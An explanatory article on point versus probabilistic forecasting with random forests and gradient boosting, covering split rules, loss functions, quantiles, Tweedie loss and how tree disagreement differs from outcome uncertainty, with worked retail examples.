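# Why point forecasts from tree ensembles are not enough, and how probabilistic forecasts express uncertainty

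## Decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting as forecasting tools

Random forests and gradient boosting are machine-learning methods that predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's sales of a product, by combining many decision trees into a tree ensemble. A tree ensemble usually returns a point forecast, which is a single number for an unknown outcome. A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the different values the outcome could take, so it also shows how likely the outcome is to fall far above or below that number. Tree ensembles can produce either kind of forecast, depending on what the trees store and which error measure is used to grow them.

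### Turning a time series into rows

A decision tree has no built-in notion of time. It learns from a table in which each row is one case, with several input columns and a target column that holds the value to predict. An analyst who wants a forecast therefore rewrites the time series as such a table. Here is one week of invented sales for a single product:

| Day | Sales the day before | Weekend? | Price | Sales (target) |
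|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | no | 5 | 12 |
| Tuesday | 12 | no | 5 | 10 |
| Wednesday | 10 | no | 4 | 16 |
| Thursday | 16 | no | 4 | 18 |
| Friday | 18 | no | 5 | 14 |
| Saturday | 14 | yes | 5 | 24 |
| Sunday | 24 | yes | 5 | 18 |

The second column is the target column moved down by one day (Monday's 20 comes from the Sunday before). Forecasters call such past values lag features. The calendar and price columns add information missing from past sales. Price helps only if the shop sets it in advance, because the forecaster must know every input when making the forecast.

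scikit-learn's *Lagged features for time series forecasting*, a worked example in the documentation of a popular Python library, applies the same recipe to 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals. Its 13 inputs include the counts one, two and three hours earlier, the counts at the same hour a day and a week earlier, and the mean, highest and lowest counts over the past day and the past week. The longest lag reaches back a week and one hour. The first 169 hours therefore lack a complete past and drop out, which leaves 17,210 rows.

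The horizon of a forecast is the number of time steps it looks ahead. Both tables have a horizon of one step, which is a day for the shop and an hour for the bicycles. With a longer horizon, the forecaster can't fill in some of the columns. For example, a forecast made on Monday evening for Friday cannot use Thursday's sales. One solution is to train a separate model for each horizon, using only the lags that are known when the forecast is made. Another is recursive forecasting, in which the model forecasts Tuesday's sales, that forecast replaces the actual figure in Wednesday's row, and so on until Friday.

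Time order also matters in testing, because a random division of the rows lets the model train on hours that come after the ones it has to predict, which no real forecaster could do. In the bicycle example, a gradient boosting model missed by an average of 39% of the true count under a random division, and by 44% in a test period that followed the training period. Two further tests in time order gave 28% and 37%, so the example does little to show how much a random division distorts the measured error.

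### Regression trees

A regression tree is a decision tree whose target is a number. Each node of the tree holds a yes/no question about one input, such as "is the price at most 4.50?", and a row follows its answers downwards until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* gives the rule by which the training algorithm picks the questions. At a node with *n* rows, the algorithm tries the available inputs and thresholds, divides the rows into a left and a right group each time, and computes

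*G* = (*n*_left / *n*) × *H*_left + (*n*_right / *n*) × *H*_right

where *H* is the average squared distance between the targets in a group and that group's own mean. It keeps the question with the smallest *G*, then repeats the search inside each of the two groups.

In the shop's table, the seven targets have a mean of 16, and their average squared distance from it is 18.3. The weekend question separates five weekdays with a mean of 14 from two weekend days with a mean of 21, which gives a *G* of 8.3. The best question about the previous day's sales gives 14.7 and the price question gives 17.9, so the weekend question has the lowest *G* and goes at the top. Among the weekdays, the best split is by price, with a mean of 17 for the two days at the lower price and 12 for the three at full price. If the user requires at least two rows in every leaf, the tree stops growing here, with three leaves.

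To forecast a new day, the tree assigns it to a leaf and returns the mean of the training outcomes there. The forecast is 21 for any weekend day, 17 for a weekday at the lower price and 12 for a weekday at full price. The tree returns the mean because it was fitted with squared error, the default in scikit-learn's *DecisionTreeRegressor*, and the mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the values in a leaf. A tree fitted with absolute error returns the median.

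A tree predicts the same value for every row in a leaf, so its predictions form flat steps and it extrapolates poorly. If the shop cuts the price to 2, the tree still forecasts 17 on a weekday, because no training row had a price below 4. For the same reason, a tree trained to predict the level of sales cannot follow a rising trend past its highest leaf average. A common remedy is to forecast the change in sales and add it to the last known level.

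A single tree is built by a greedy search, which picks the best question at each node without looking ahead and so can miss the best tree overall. Finding the best tree is computationally intractable in general. Single trees are also unstable, because a small change in the data can alter an early question and everything below it. A tree that grows until each leaf holds one row memorises its training outcomes, including the noise. The two kinds of ensemble deal with these weaknesses in opposite ways.

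### Random forests

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, combined two sources of randomness. Each tree trains on its own bootstrap sample, which has as many rows as the original table but is drawn at random with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. At each node, the algorithm considers only a small random group of the inputs. The trees grow to full size without pruning (cutting back branches afterwards). For a numerical target, the forest's forecast is the average of its trees' forecasts.

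Suppose one bootstrap sample of the shop's week contains Saturday twice and omits Sunday. In a tree fitted to that sample, a weekend leaf returns 24. A tree whose sample contains Sunday twice and omits Saturday returns 18, and one whose sample contains each day once returns 21. Averaging over many trees cancels much of this sampling variation.

How much it cancels depends on how alike the trees are. Let σ² be the variance of one tree's prediction, meaning how much that prediction varies from one training sample to another, and let ρ be the correlation between the predictions of two trees. The average of *B* trees then has variance

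ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / *B*

Adding trees shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. Only a lower correlation reduces the first term, which is why the inputs are chosen at random. Breiman's analysis of regression forests also ties the gain over a single tree to the correlation between the trees' errors. According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, however, the library by default considers all inputs at every node for numerical targets, so the variety among trees comes mainly from the bootstrap.

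Each bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the rows, called out-of-bag rows. The trees that did not train on a given row can predict it, and their errors estimate accuracy on new data without a separate test set. For time series, this estimate has the same flaw as a random split into training and test rows, because the trees may have trained on days after the one they are predicting.

### Gradient boosting

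A random forest averages large trees that could each have grown alone. Gradient boosting, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced, builds small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors that the previous ones have left. With squared error the procedure starts from the mean of all targets. It computes the residuals, that is, the actual values minus the current predictions, fits a small tree to them, and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the predictions. Then it computes new residuals and repeats. After *M* rounds the prediction for inputs *x* is

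*F*(*x*) = *F*₀ + ν × [*h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … + *h*_M(*x*)]

where *F*₀ is the starting mean, each *h* is one small tree, and ν is the learning rate, the fraction just mentioned.

For the shop, *F*₀ is 16 and the residuals from Monday to Sunday are −4, −6, 0, 2, −2, 8 and 2. A tree with a single question again splits on the weekend. Its leaves hold the average residuals, −2 for weekdays and +5 for the weekend. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weekday prediction moves from 16 to 15.8 and the weekend prediction to 16.5. Saturday's residual falls from 8 to 7.5, and the next tree is fitted to the updated residuals. The first nine trees all split on the weekend. By then, so little of the weekend effect remains in the residuals that a split on price reduces the error more, so the tenth tree splits on price.

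Small steps (a low learning rate) slow training, but according to scikit-learn they tend to give better accuracy on new data. The number of trees also needs more care in boosting than in a random forest. Breiman proved that the error of a forest that predicts categories settles to a limit as trees are added. But a boosted model that keeps correcting its errors will eventually fit the noise, so users commonly stop adding trees once the error on held-out data stops falling.

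Gradient boosting is named after the gradient of the loss. For squared error, the residual is proportional to the negative gradient, which is the direction in which changing the prediction lowers the error fastest. The method generalises to any other differentiable loss by fitting the next tree to that loss's negative gradient. Changing the loss therefore changes which feature of the outcome the model estimates, while the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

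As XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* points out, random forests and boosted models are both sums of trees and differ in how they are trained. Forests combine deep trees that individually overfit, while boosting combines shallow trees that individually underfit.

### Why forecasters use trees

Tree models are practical partly because their inputs don't need rescaling. A question such as "is the price at most 4.50?" depends only on the order of the values, so prices in cents produce the same tree as prices in euros. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with neural networks, whose training is often highly sensitive to the scale of the inputs. The difference matters in retail, where one product sells thousands of units a day and another sells none for weeks. Trees also have no difficulty with lag features that are mostly zeros.

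Missing values need little preparation. At each split during training, scikit-learn's gradient boosting software tries sending the rows with a missing value each way and keeps the direction that reduces the error more. If an input had no missing values in training, a later row that is missing it goes to the side that received more training rows.

Januschowski and colleagues also stress that the default settings work well. They cite an entry in the M5 competition, a large retail forecasting contest in which gradient boosting won both tracks. The entry used the LightGBM software with little work on designing input columns and still finished 59th for accuracy. DeepAR, a neural forecasting model, did poorly on the same data with its defaults but improved greatly when one setting was changed. These are single cases, which the paper describes as subjectively chosen, and they concern the neural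 software of 2021. The popularity of tree ensembles is easier to document. In the 2019 and 2020 surveys by Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, random forests and gradient-boosted trees ranked second and third in popularity, behind linear and logistic regression.

### Distributions, quantiles and the default output

Two days with identical inputs can have different sales. A probability distribution describes this variation by giving the probability of each possible outcome or range of outcomes. A distribution used as a forecast for given inputs is called a predictive distribution.

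The cumulative distribution function, usually written *F*(*y*), describes a distribution by giving the probability that the outcome is at most *y*. (This *F* is unrelated to the boosted model *F* above.) Suppose that for next Saturday *F*(15) = 0.1, *F*(20) = 0.5 and *F*(30) = 0.9. The chance of selling more than 15 units but no more than 30 is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Quantiles invert this function, going from a probability to the value that the outcome stays at or below with that probability. If *F* first reaches 0.9 at 30 units, the 0.9 quantile is 30, and a shop that stocks 30 units will meet all of Saturday's demand with probability 0.9. The 0.5 quantile, here 20, is the median.

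For a continuous quantity such as temperature, any exact value has probability zero, so a density replaces the list of probabilities. The density is the slope of the cumulative distribution function. It is high where outcomes concentrate, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the outcome falls between them.

Standard software returns none of this by default. scikit-learn's *RandomForestRegressor* grows 100 trees with squared error and outputs the mean of their predictions. The gradient boosting library XGBoost also defaults to squared error, with trees up to six questions deep and a learning rate of 0.3. These settings are from the documentation for version 3.3.0, released in July (XGBoost, 2026). LightGBM's *Parameters* lists squared error as the default too, with 100 rounds, at most 31 leaves per tree and a learning rate of 0.1. Gradient boosting in all three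 libraries includes a loss for estimating quantiles, but the user has to select it. Otherwise the prediction function returns one number for each row.

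## What a single forecast number means and what it leaves out

By default, a tree ensemble minimises squared error, so it estimates the mean outcome. Minimising a different error measure, or loss, can produce a very different forecast from the same data.

### How the loss decides the number

Suppose leaf A of a tree holds ten past daily sales figures for a slow-selling product: seven 0s, a 3, a 5 and a 12. The table gives the average loss over these ten figures for three forecasts the leaf could return. The last column uses the pinball loss, which weights under-forecasts and over-forecasts differently.

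| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Pinball loss at level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

The mean of the ten figures is 2, which gives the lowest squared error, even though the product never sold exactly 2 units. The median, 0, gives the lowest absolute error, and the 0.9 quantile, 5, gives the lowest pinball loss at level 0.9.

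The same holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Let *m* be the mean of the outcome *y*. For any forecast *x*,

average of (*y* − *x*)² = average of (*y* − *m*)² + (*m* − *x*)²

because the deviations *y* − *m* average to zero. Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it vanishes when *x* equals *m*.

Raising the forecast by a tiny amount increases the absolute error by that amount for every outcome at or below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above it. This lowers the average error as long as more than half of the outcomes lie above the forecast, so the median minimizes the average error. In leaf A, seven of the ten outcomes are 0, so any increase from 0 makes the average error worse.

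The pinball loss for a forecast *q* at level τ, a number between 0 and 1, is

τ × (*y* − *q*) if *y* ≥ *q*

(1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) if *y* < *q*

At level 0.9, each unit of under-forecast costs 0.9 and each unit of over-forecast costs 0.1. If the forecast rises slightly, the loss grows at the rate 1 − τ for the share *F*(*q*) of outcomes at or below it and falls at the rate τ for the rest. The net rate of change is

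(1 − τ) × *F*(*q*) − τ × (1 − *F*(*q*)) = *F*(*q*) − τ

As *q* increases, the average loss falls while *F*(*q*) is below τ and rises once *F*(*q*) is above τ, so the minimum is at the τ quantile. (In leaf A, every number from 5 to 12 gives the lowest loss, and by convention the quantile is the smallest of them, 5.) At level 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and the quantile is the median. Quantile forecasts at many closely spaced levels approximate the whole predictive distribution (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024, *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*).

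A tree ensemble trained with squared error estimates the conditional mean for every input, which is the average outcome among cases with the same input values. Averaging the trees' means still gives an estimate of a mean, but averaging their medians need not give a median. For example, if three trees return medians of 0, 0 and 3 for the same input, the forest's average is 1, which may not be the median outcome for that input.

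### A point forecast needs a stated target

People who ask for a forecast often don't specify which feature of the distribution they want. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that requesting "some" point forecast and scoring it with "some" error measure is "not a meaningful endeavor".

He supports this with a simulation of a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A statistician knows the distribution behind each day's price and forecasts its true mean. An optimist forecasts 5 every day, and a pessimist forecasts 0.05. The statistician does best under squared error, averaging 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error, the pessimist does slightly better than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97. The optimist does best when the error is divided by the forecast.

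The statistician loses to people with no skill because the prices are strongly skewed. They are low on most days and very high on a few, so the median is only 0.455 times the mean. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, but the statistician was forecasting the mean. If she knows the scoring rule in advance and forecasts the median instead, her absolute error falls to 0.86 and she beats both rivals. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a point forecast should either announce the error measure beforehand or name the feature they want, such as the mean or the 0.9 quantile. In the second case, the error measure must be consistent with that feature, meaning that forecasting the feature gives the lowest expected error.

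This matters in business, where a popular measure, the absolute percentage error, favors forecasts that are too low. A forecast below a positive outcome can miss by at most 100%, while a forecast above it can miss by any percentage. In Gneiting's simulation, the best strategy under this measure was to forecast a number as close to zero as possible. In a 2007 survey he cites, 44% of respondents used the measure and 9% used squared error.

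The mismatch between forecast and score also affects current machine-learning research. In *ScoringBench*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) observe that two prominent benchmarks for tabular data evaluate models using only point measures, such as the square root of the average squared error. These measures reward a good conditional mean, even for models that output full distributions. When they scored models on 101 data sets with a range of measures, the models' ranking changed with the measure.

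Gneiting's advice assumes that the user knows which feature of the distribution to request. According to *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), a later paper on the same theory, it is rarely evident which feature a point forecast should report. With a predictive distribution, the user doesn't have to choose in advance, and can compute the mean, the median or any quantile later.

### Two leaves with the same mean

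Leaf B also holds ten sales figures: 1, eight 2s and 3. Its mean is 2, the same as that of leaf A.

| | Leaf A | Leaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 quantile | 5 | 2 |
| Average squared distance from the mean | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of days without a sale | 70% | 0% |
| Share of days with more than 3 sales | 20% | 0% |

If two leaves of a tree each contain ten training outcomes with a mean of 2, the product in one leaf may sell about 2 units every day, while the product in the other usually sells nothing and occasionally sells 12. A tree fitted with squared error replaces the outcomes in each leaf with their mean, so its forecast for a new day is 2 in both cases. A shop that sees only the forecast cannot tell the two products apart, even though the training rows contain the difference.

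### Why mean-based splits miss changes in spread

Information can also disappear earlier, while the tree is growing. The usual split rule picks the question that most reduces the average squared distance from the group means. Koemen (2026), in *Distributional Split Criteria for Random Forests*, writes the quantity that the rule maximises as

gain = (*n*_left × *n*_right / *n*²) × (mean_left − mean_right)²

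This follows from the identity for squared error above. Within each group, the average squared distance from the parent's mean equals the average squared distance from the group's own mean plus the squared gap between the two means. The split removes only the squared gaps, and their weighted sum simplifies to the formula. For the weekend question in the shop's week of sales, the gain is (5 × 2 / 49) × (14 − 21)² = 10, which matches the drop from 18.3 to 8.3.

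Now suppose the outcomes of leaves A and B start in one node of 20 rows, and a question about some input would separate them perfectly. Both groups have a mean of 2, so the gain is zero. Any other question whose groups differ slightly in their means, even by chance, scores higher. Boosting with squared error has the same problem. Once the current prediction is 2 for all 20 rows, the residuals average zero in both groups, so separating them does not reduce the error.

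Hothorn and Zeileis (2017) demonstrate the effect on simulated data in *Transformation Forests*. The outcome had a normal distribution whose variance jumped when one input passed 0.5, and ten other inputs were pure noise. A single split at 0.5 would have captured the whole pattern. They fitted a quantile regression forest, which grows its trees with the usual split rule but reads quantiles from the training outcomes in the leaves. Even with 10,000 observations, the split at 0.5 played no important role, and the forest estimated the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles poorly. Keeping the outcomes in the leaves therefore doesn't fully solve the problem if the splits leave low-variance and high-variance cases mixed together.

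Other split rules can detect such differences. *Wilcoxon Random Forests for Robust Distributional Prediction* (Shi, Shepherd and Li, 2026) describes one that picks the question that reduces pinball loss the most. Separating the 20 rows from leaves A and B into their two groups lowers the average pinball loss at level 0.9 from 0.65 to 0.55, which is an improvement under this rule. But the user must choose the quantile levels before growing the tree. *Distributional Random Forests* (Ćevid, Michel and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a rule that picks the question that makes the outcome distributions of the two groups differ most, by a measure that responds to any kind of difference.

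Koemen recommends mean-based splitting as the default for a single numerical outcome. He compared it with several distribution-based rules while holding the forest's other settings fixed. On two synthetic problems with strong structure beyond the mean, the distribution-based rules gave better predictive distributions in all ten paired runs when the forest used separate rows to choose the splits and to fill the leaves. They also did better on California house prices. Mean-based splitting did better on wine-quality data, and on a third benchmark it did better than some of the alternatives and worse than others. A fourth data set, with 300 training rows, was too noisy to show which rules were better. Koemen's explanation is that a rule sensitive to every feature of the distribution is less able to find differences in the mean, so it helps only when the other differences are large enough to estimate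 from the rows in a node.

### When the mean is enough and when it is not

Hothorn, Kneib and Bühlmann (2012) open *Conditional Transformation Models* by claiming that the "ultimate goal of regression analysis" is information about the whole distribution of the outcome given the inputs. They write that most established models estimate only the mean of this distribution and assume that its spread and shape do not change with the inputs. März and Kneib (2022) agree in *Distributional Gradient Boosting Machines* and add that minimising squared error is equivalent to assuming a normal distribution with constant variance.

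The equivalence holds for fitting, because both procedures choose the same mean. It can mislead, however, because minimizing squared error targets the mean of any distribution with finite variance, normal or not. The assumption of normality becomes necessary when someone wants to turn the mean into probabilities. Whether reporting only the mean loses something serious therefore depends on the distribution.

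Suppose that daily demand is normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 3, whatever the inputs. Because the distribution is symmetric, its mean and median coincide, so squared and absolute error lead to the same forecast. The 0.9 quantile is 3.8 units above the forecast, so it is 23.8 when the forecast is 20 and 53.8 when the forecast is 50. The forecaster needs only the standard deviation to recover the entire distribution from the forecast, and can estimate it from errors on held-out data. Changing how the trees split also brings little benefit in this case. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, a forest that split on the ranks of the outcomes performed about as well as a standard quantile regression forest when the errors were symmetric with constant spread, and better when the outcomes were skewed or their spread varied.

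A single number cannot show that an outcome's distribution has two peaks. Suppose a café beside a concert hall serves 50 to 70 customers on a quiet evening and 290 to 310 when there is a concert. If the chance of a concert is one half and the model has no input that indicates whether one will take place, the mean forecast is about 180 customers, which never occurs. Averaging over possible futures also makes a series of mean forecasts smoother than real sales. The median is no better, because every number from 70 to 290 has the same expected absolute error. A small change in the chance of a concert also moves the median from one end of that gap to the other. Even a range from 50 to 310 doesn't show that the counts between 70 and 290 never occur. The best remedy is to add the concert schedule as an input, so that the forecast for each kind of evening has one peak. If the schedule is unavailable,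 only a forecast of the distribution can show the two likely outcomes.

In leaf A, the median of 0 is the most common outcome, but it doesn't show how much the product sells when it does sell. The mean of 2 has a practical advantage because means can be added. If ten products each have leaf A's distribution, their expected total is 20 units a day, but their medians sum to 0. If their sales are also independent, the chance that none of them sells on a given day is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so a forecast of zero for the total would nearly always be too low.

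Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) ran into this problem in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, which compares forecasting models on public retail data. One of them, a pretrained model called TimesFM, can return either a mean or a median. Its median forecasts for the daily sales from the M5 competition fell well below the actual totals, so Iyer and Dabbeeru used its mean. The mean is the right number for planning total volume, but it doesn't show how often a single product will sell nothing or how many units it might sell on a busy day.

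### What the Tweedie loss changes

Forecasters of sparse sales often replace squared error with the Tweedie loss. Iyer and Dabbeeru used it for LightGBM on seven of their nine data sets, and a related loss, the Poisson, on the other two. The loss comes from the Tweedie family of distributions, which for the settings used here combine a positive probability of exactly zero with a continuous range of positive values. For an outcome *y* and a forecast μ, Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025), in *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*, give it as

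loss = −*y* × μ^(1−*p*) / (1 − *p*) + μ^(2−*p*) / (2 − *p*)

where the user sets the power *p* between 1 and 2. The slope of this loss with respect to the forecast is (μ − *y*) / μ^*p*. Its average over the outcomes is zero only when μ equals their mean. The Tweedie loss therefore targets the same feature as squared error, and its best forecast is 2 in both leaf A and leaf B.

Under squared error, a miss of a given size has the same influence on training whether the forecast is 1 unit or 1,000, so products with high and variable sales can dominate training. Dividing by μ^*p* reduces the influence of misses on high forecasts. This suits data in which the variance grows with the mean, and it can give a better estimate of the mean from a limited number of rows. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) reports such a gain for device sales. Models trained with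 squared error on the actual sales performed very poorly throughout, while Tweedie models had much less bias and in a few regions also beat the existing benchmark, which included a bias correction.

A better estimate of the mean still leaves out how much sales vary around it. A full Tweedie distribution has a third parameter, the dispersion φ, which sets the variance to φμ^*p*. With a mean of 2 and a power of 1.5, a dispersion of 1 gives a 6% chance of no sales, while a dispersion of 8 gives a 70% chance, the same as in leaf A. Damato and colleagues show that the loss above, which contains no dispersion, corresponds to fixing φ at 1 and dropping another factor that shapes the distribution. They also note that the tree-based and neural models trained with it return only point forecasts. Anyone who treated the output as a full Tweedie distribution with a dispersion of 1 would badly underestimate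 how often the product in leaf A sells nothing.

Forecasters can obtain a distribution by also estimating the missing parameters. *Insurance Premium Prediction via Gradient Tree-Boosted Tweedie Compound Poisson Models* (Yang, Qian and Zou, 2015) does this for car insurance, where most policies have no claims. It uses boosted trees for the mean and estimates the power and the dispersion separately. *Dispersion Modeling in Zero-inflated Tweedie Models* (2024) uses LightGBM to model the mean, the dispersion and an extra probability of zero, so all three can vary with the inputs.

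## Why disagreement among the trees is not the uncertainty of the outcome

A random forest of 500 trees computes 500 forecasts and averages them. The standard deviation of those forecasts mainly reflects how much a tree's forecast depends on the training cases and splits that the tree happened to get. The outcome can vary a hundred times as much as the forecasts do. Some researchers still treat the trees' forecasts as a predictive distribution. *AutoTandemML* (2025), a machine-learning study of design problems, trains forests of 150 trees and uses the standard deviation of their forecasts to estimate "predictive uncertainty".

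### Outcome noise and model uncertainty

Outcome noise, also called aleatoric or data uncertainty, is the variation in the outcome that remains even if the forecaster knows the true distribution given the inputs. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic or knowledge uncertainty, is doubt about the model, which more data can reduce.

Suppose an outcome is either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and no input helps to predict which. There are 10,000 training cases, and every tree is a single leaf that returns the mean of its bootstrap sample. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 50, so the mean of 10,000 of them has a standard deviation of 50 / √10,000 = 0.5. If the training mean is 50, about 95% of the trees' forecasts lie between 49 and 51. That range would always be wrong as a forecast of the next outcome, which can only be 0 or 100.

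The range does make sense as a confidence interval for the conditional mean. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures a fixed, unknown quantity in 95% of repeated samples. A 95% prediction interval should contain the next outcome with probability 95%, so here it must include both 0 and 100. With a million training cases, the confidence interval would shrink to about 49.9 to 50.1, but the prediction interval would still need to run from 0 to 100. A shop can use a confidence interval to judge how well it knows its average Saturday sales, but it needs a prediction interval to decide how much to stock for next Saturday.

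### The three parts of a forest's error

The variance formula for a forest in the first section describes only the forecast, without the noise in the outcome. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, gives a decomposition that includes both. It holds the training inputs fixed and lets the outcomes and the forest's random choices vary. For a forest of *B* trees and a new case with inputs *x*,

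variance of (outcome − forecast) = σ²(*x*) + *v*(*x*) / *B* + *C*(*x*)

- σ²(*x*) is the outcome noise.
- *v*(*x*) is the variance between trees grown on the same training data. Dividing it by *B* gives the Monte Carlo error, which arises because the forest averages a finite number of random trees.
- *C*(*x*) is the covariance between two trees' forecasts when the training outcomes are drawn afresh. It equals the variance that the forecast would still have with infinitely many trees.

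In the example, the outcome noise is 2,500, the Monte Carlo error is 0.25 / *B* for *B* trees, and the covariance is 0.25. A forest of 100 trees has an error variance of 2,500 + 0.0025 + 0.25. Adding trees reduces only the Monte Carlo error. If 5,050 of the 10,000 training outcomes happen to be 100, the trees' forecasts center on 50.5, and extra trees only bring the forest's average closer to 50.5.

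Here *v* and *C* are equal because each tree is the mean of a bootstrap sample, and resampling the data imitates drawing new data. In a forest with real splits they generally differ, so the spread of the trees is not even a reliable estimate of *C*. O'Connell proves that *C* is above zero whenever at least one noisy training outcome has a chance of influencing the forecast. Trees covary because they reuse the same outcomes and tend to find similar splits. In a simulation with 400 training rows, the variance of the forecast leveled off within 1.3% of a separate estimate of *C* as trees were added. Considering fewer inputs at each node lowered *C*, as did training each tree on a smaller share of the rows.

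A single data set doesn't show how the forecast would change with new outcomes, so O'Connell simulates them. The procedure estimates the mean and variance of the outcome at each training input, then generates many synthetic sets of outcomes. It trains two forests on each set and computes the covariance between their forecasts across the sets. The two forests use independent random choices, so their Monte Carlo errors add nothing to the covariance on average.

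O'Connell used all three terms to build 95% prediction intervals, which covered 94.2% and 94.5% of new outcomes in two simulated settings. Intervals with the same estimate of outcome noise but an older estimate of the forecast's variance covered about 90%. All the test cases had inputs close to those of training rows, so these results don't apply to unfamiliar inputs.

### The spread depends on leaf size

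Now suppose the trees in the example can split on an irrelevant input, such as a random number, and grow until each leaf holds one training case. Each tree then returns a single past outcome, either 0 or 100. If the cases are unrelated from tree to tree, about half the trees return 0 and half return 100. The spread of the trees now resembles the outcome distribution, although the outcome is just as uncertain as before.

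The table shows how the variance divides when each leaf is an independent random draw of cases.

| Cases per leaf | Variance between trees' forecasts | Average variance within a leaf | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 25 | 100 | 2,400 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 2,499.75 | 2,500 |

Users often tune leaf size to make the point forecast more accurate. Increasing it from 1 case per leaf to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the trees' forecasts from 50 to 0.5, while the outcome's standard deviation stays at 50.

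The sum stays the same because any outcome variation lost from one column is added to the other. *mlr3mbo* (2026) describes optimization software that offers both measures for random forests. Its "ensemble variance" option uses only the variance between trees, while its "law of total variance" option adds the variance within leaves. The second option would give 2,500 in every row of the table. But you can't tell from a variance of 2,500 that the only possible outcomes are 0 and 100.

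Even with one case per leaf, the trees in a real forest often return the outcomes of the same few cases. With one irrelevant input, a fully grown tree returns the outcome of the nearest case in its bootstrap sample. For about 63% of the trees, this is the nearest case in the whole training set, and for another 23% it is the second nearest. If both outcomes are 100, at least 86% of the trees return 100, although the true probability of 100 is one half. Averaged over many training sets, the variance between trees is only 54% of the outcome's variance. Choosing inputs at random at each node can spread the trees over more cases.

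*AutoTandemML* used scikit-learn's default leaf size, which allows leaves with a single case. On noisy data, the spread of such trees' predictions mixes outcome noise and model uncertainty in unknown proportions.

### What disagreement among boosted models can detect

Each tree in a boosted model corrects the errors of the trees before it, so the trees are not separate forecasts, and O'Connell's decomposition does not extend directly to boosting. Researchers instead train several complete boosted models and measure the disagreement among them.

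Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, did this with ten models of 1,000 trees each, which differed in their random choices during training. For numerical outcomes, each model returned the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The total variance is then

variance of the models' means + average of the models' variances

where the first term measures model uncertainty and the second outcome noise. If three models forecast means of 18, 20 and 22, each with a variance of 9, the model uncertainty is 2.7, the outcome noise is 9 and the total is 11.7.

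In one test with synthetic data, two inputs had nine categories each, which made a grid of 81 combinations. The training set had 1,000 examples of each combination, except those in a heart-shaped region, which had none. The models' total variance was arbitrary inside the heart because no data constrained it there, but the disagreement between their means perfectly separated the heart from the rest of the grid.

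On real data, Malinin and colleagues mixed ordinary test cases with rows from an unrelated data set and checked whether the unrelated rows received higher uncertainty. A score of 50 corresponds to guessing and 100 to perfect separation. On data from a power plant, disagreement among the trees scored 72 and total variance scored 51. On another data set, disagreement scored only 45, so it does not reliably identify unrelated rows.

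Disagreement was much worse than total variance at predicting which forecasts would have large errors. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 100 is the best possible, disagreement scored 8 on the power-plant data and total variance scored 31. A single model's variance scored 30, so nine extra models added only one point. Outcome noise was usually much larger than disagreement, and this noise causes errors even on familiar inputs.

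Disagreement among the trees can also show where to collect more data, since new data reduce model uncertainty but not outcome noise. *AutoTandemML* uses the spread of its trees' predictions this way, which is easier to justify than using the spread as a forecast of the outcome.

Training ten models takes about ten times as much computation as training one, so Malinin and colleagues also tried treating partly trained stages of a single model as the ensemble. These stages are strongly correlated, and on the power-plant data the score for foreign rows fell from 73 to 57. *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (Ustimenko, Beliakov and Prokhorenkova, 2022) introduced a principled way to produce more varied models. The method draws a random function, subtracts it from the training outcomes, fits a boosted model to the result and adds the function back. Repeating this gives a set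 of models whose disagreement, still a measure of model uncertainty, detected unfamiliar inputs better than the 2020 ensembles did.

### Confidence, prediction and reproduction intervals for boosting

*Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (Fang, Tan and Hooker, 2025) distinguishes three intervals for a boosted model. The confidence interval is for the conditional mean, and the prediction interval is for a new outcome. The reproduction interval is for the forecast that the same method would give if it were retrained on a newly collected data set.

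Their formulas use the fact that, after many rounds, the forecast of their modified boosting method approaches a weighted sum of the training outcomes. *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome noise. The table gives the 95% intervals and illustrates them with the 0-or-100 example, where each of the 10,000 outcomes has a weight of 1/10,000, so *R* is 0.01.

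| Interval | Distance from the forecast to each end | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1.96 × σ × *R* | 49.0 to 51.0 |
| Reproduction | 1.96 × σ × √2 × *R* | 48.6 to 51.4 |
| Prediction | 1.96 × σ × √(1 + *R*²) | −48 to 148 |

The factor √2 appears because the difference between two independent forecasts has twice the variance of one. The 1 under the root in the last row stands for the noise in the new outcome. Without it, the prediction interval would equal the confidence interval. The multiplier 1.96 is exact only for normal noise. In the example, the prediction interval contains every possible outcome but also extends to values that never occur.

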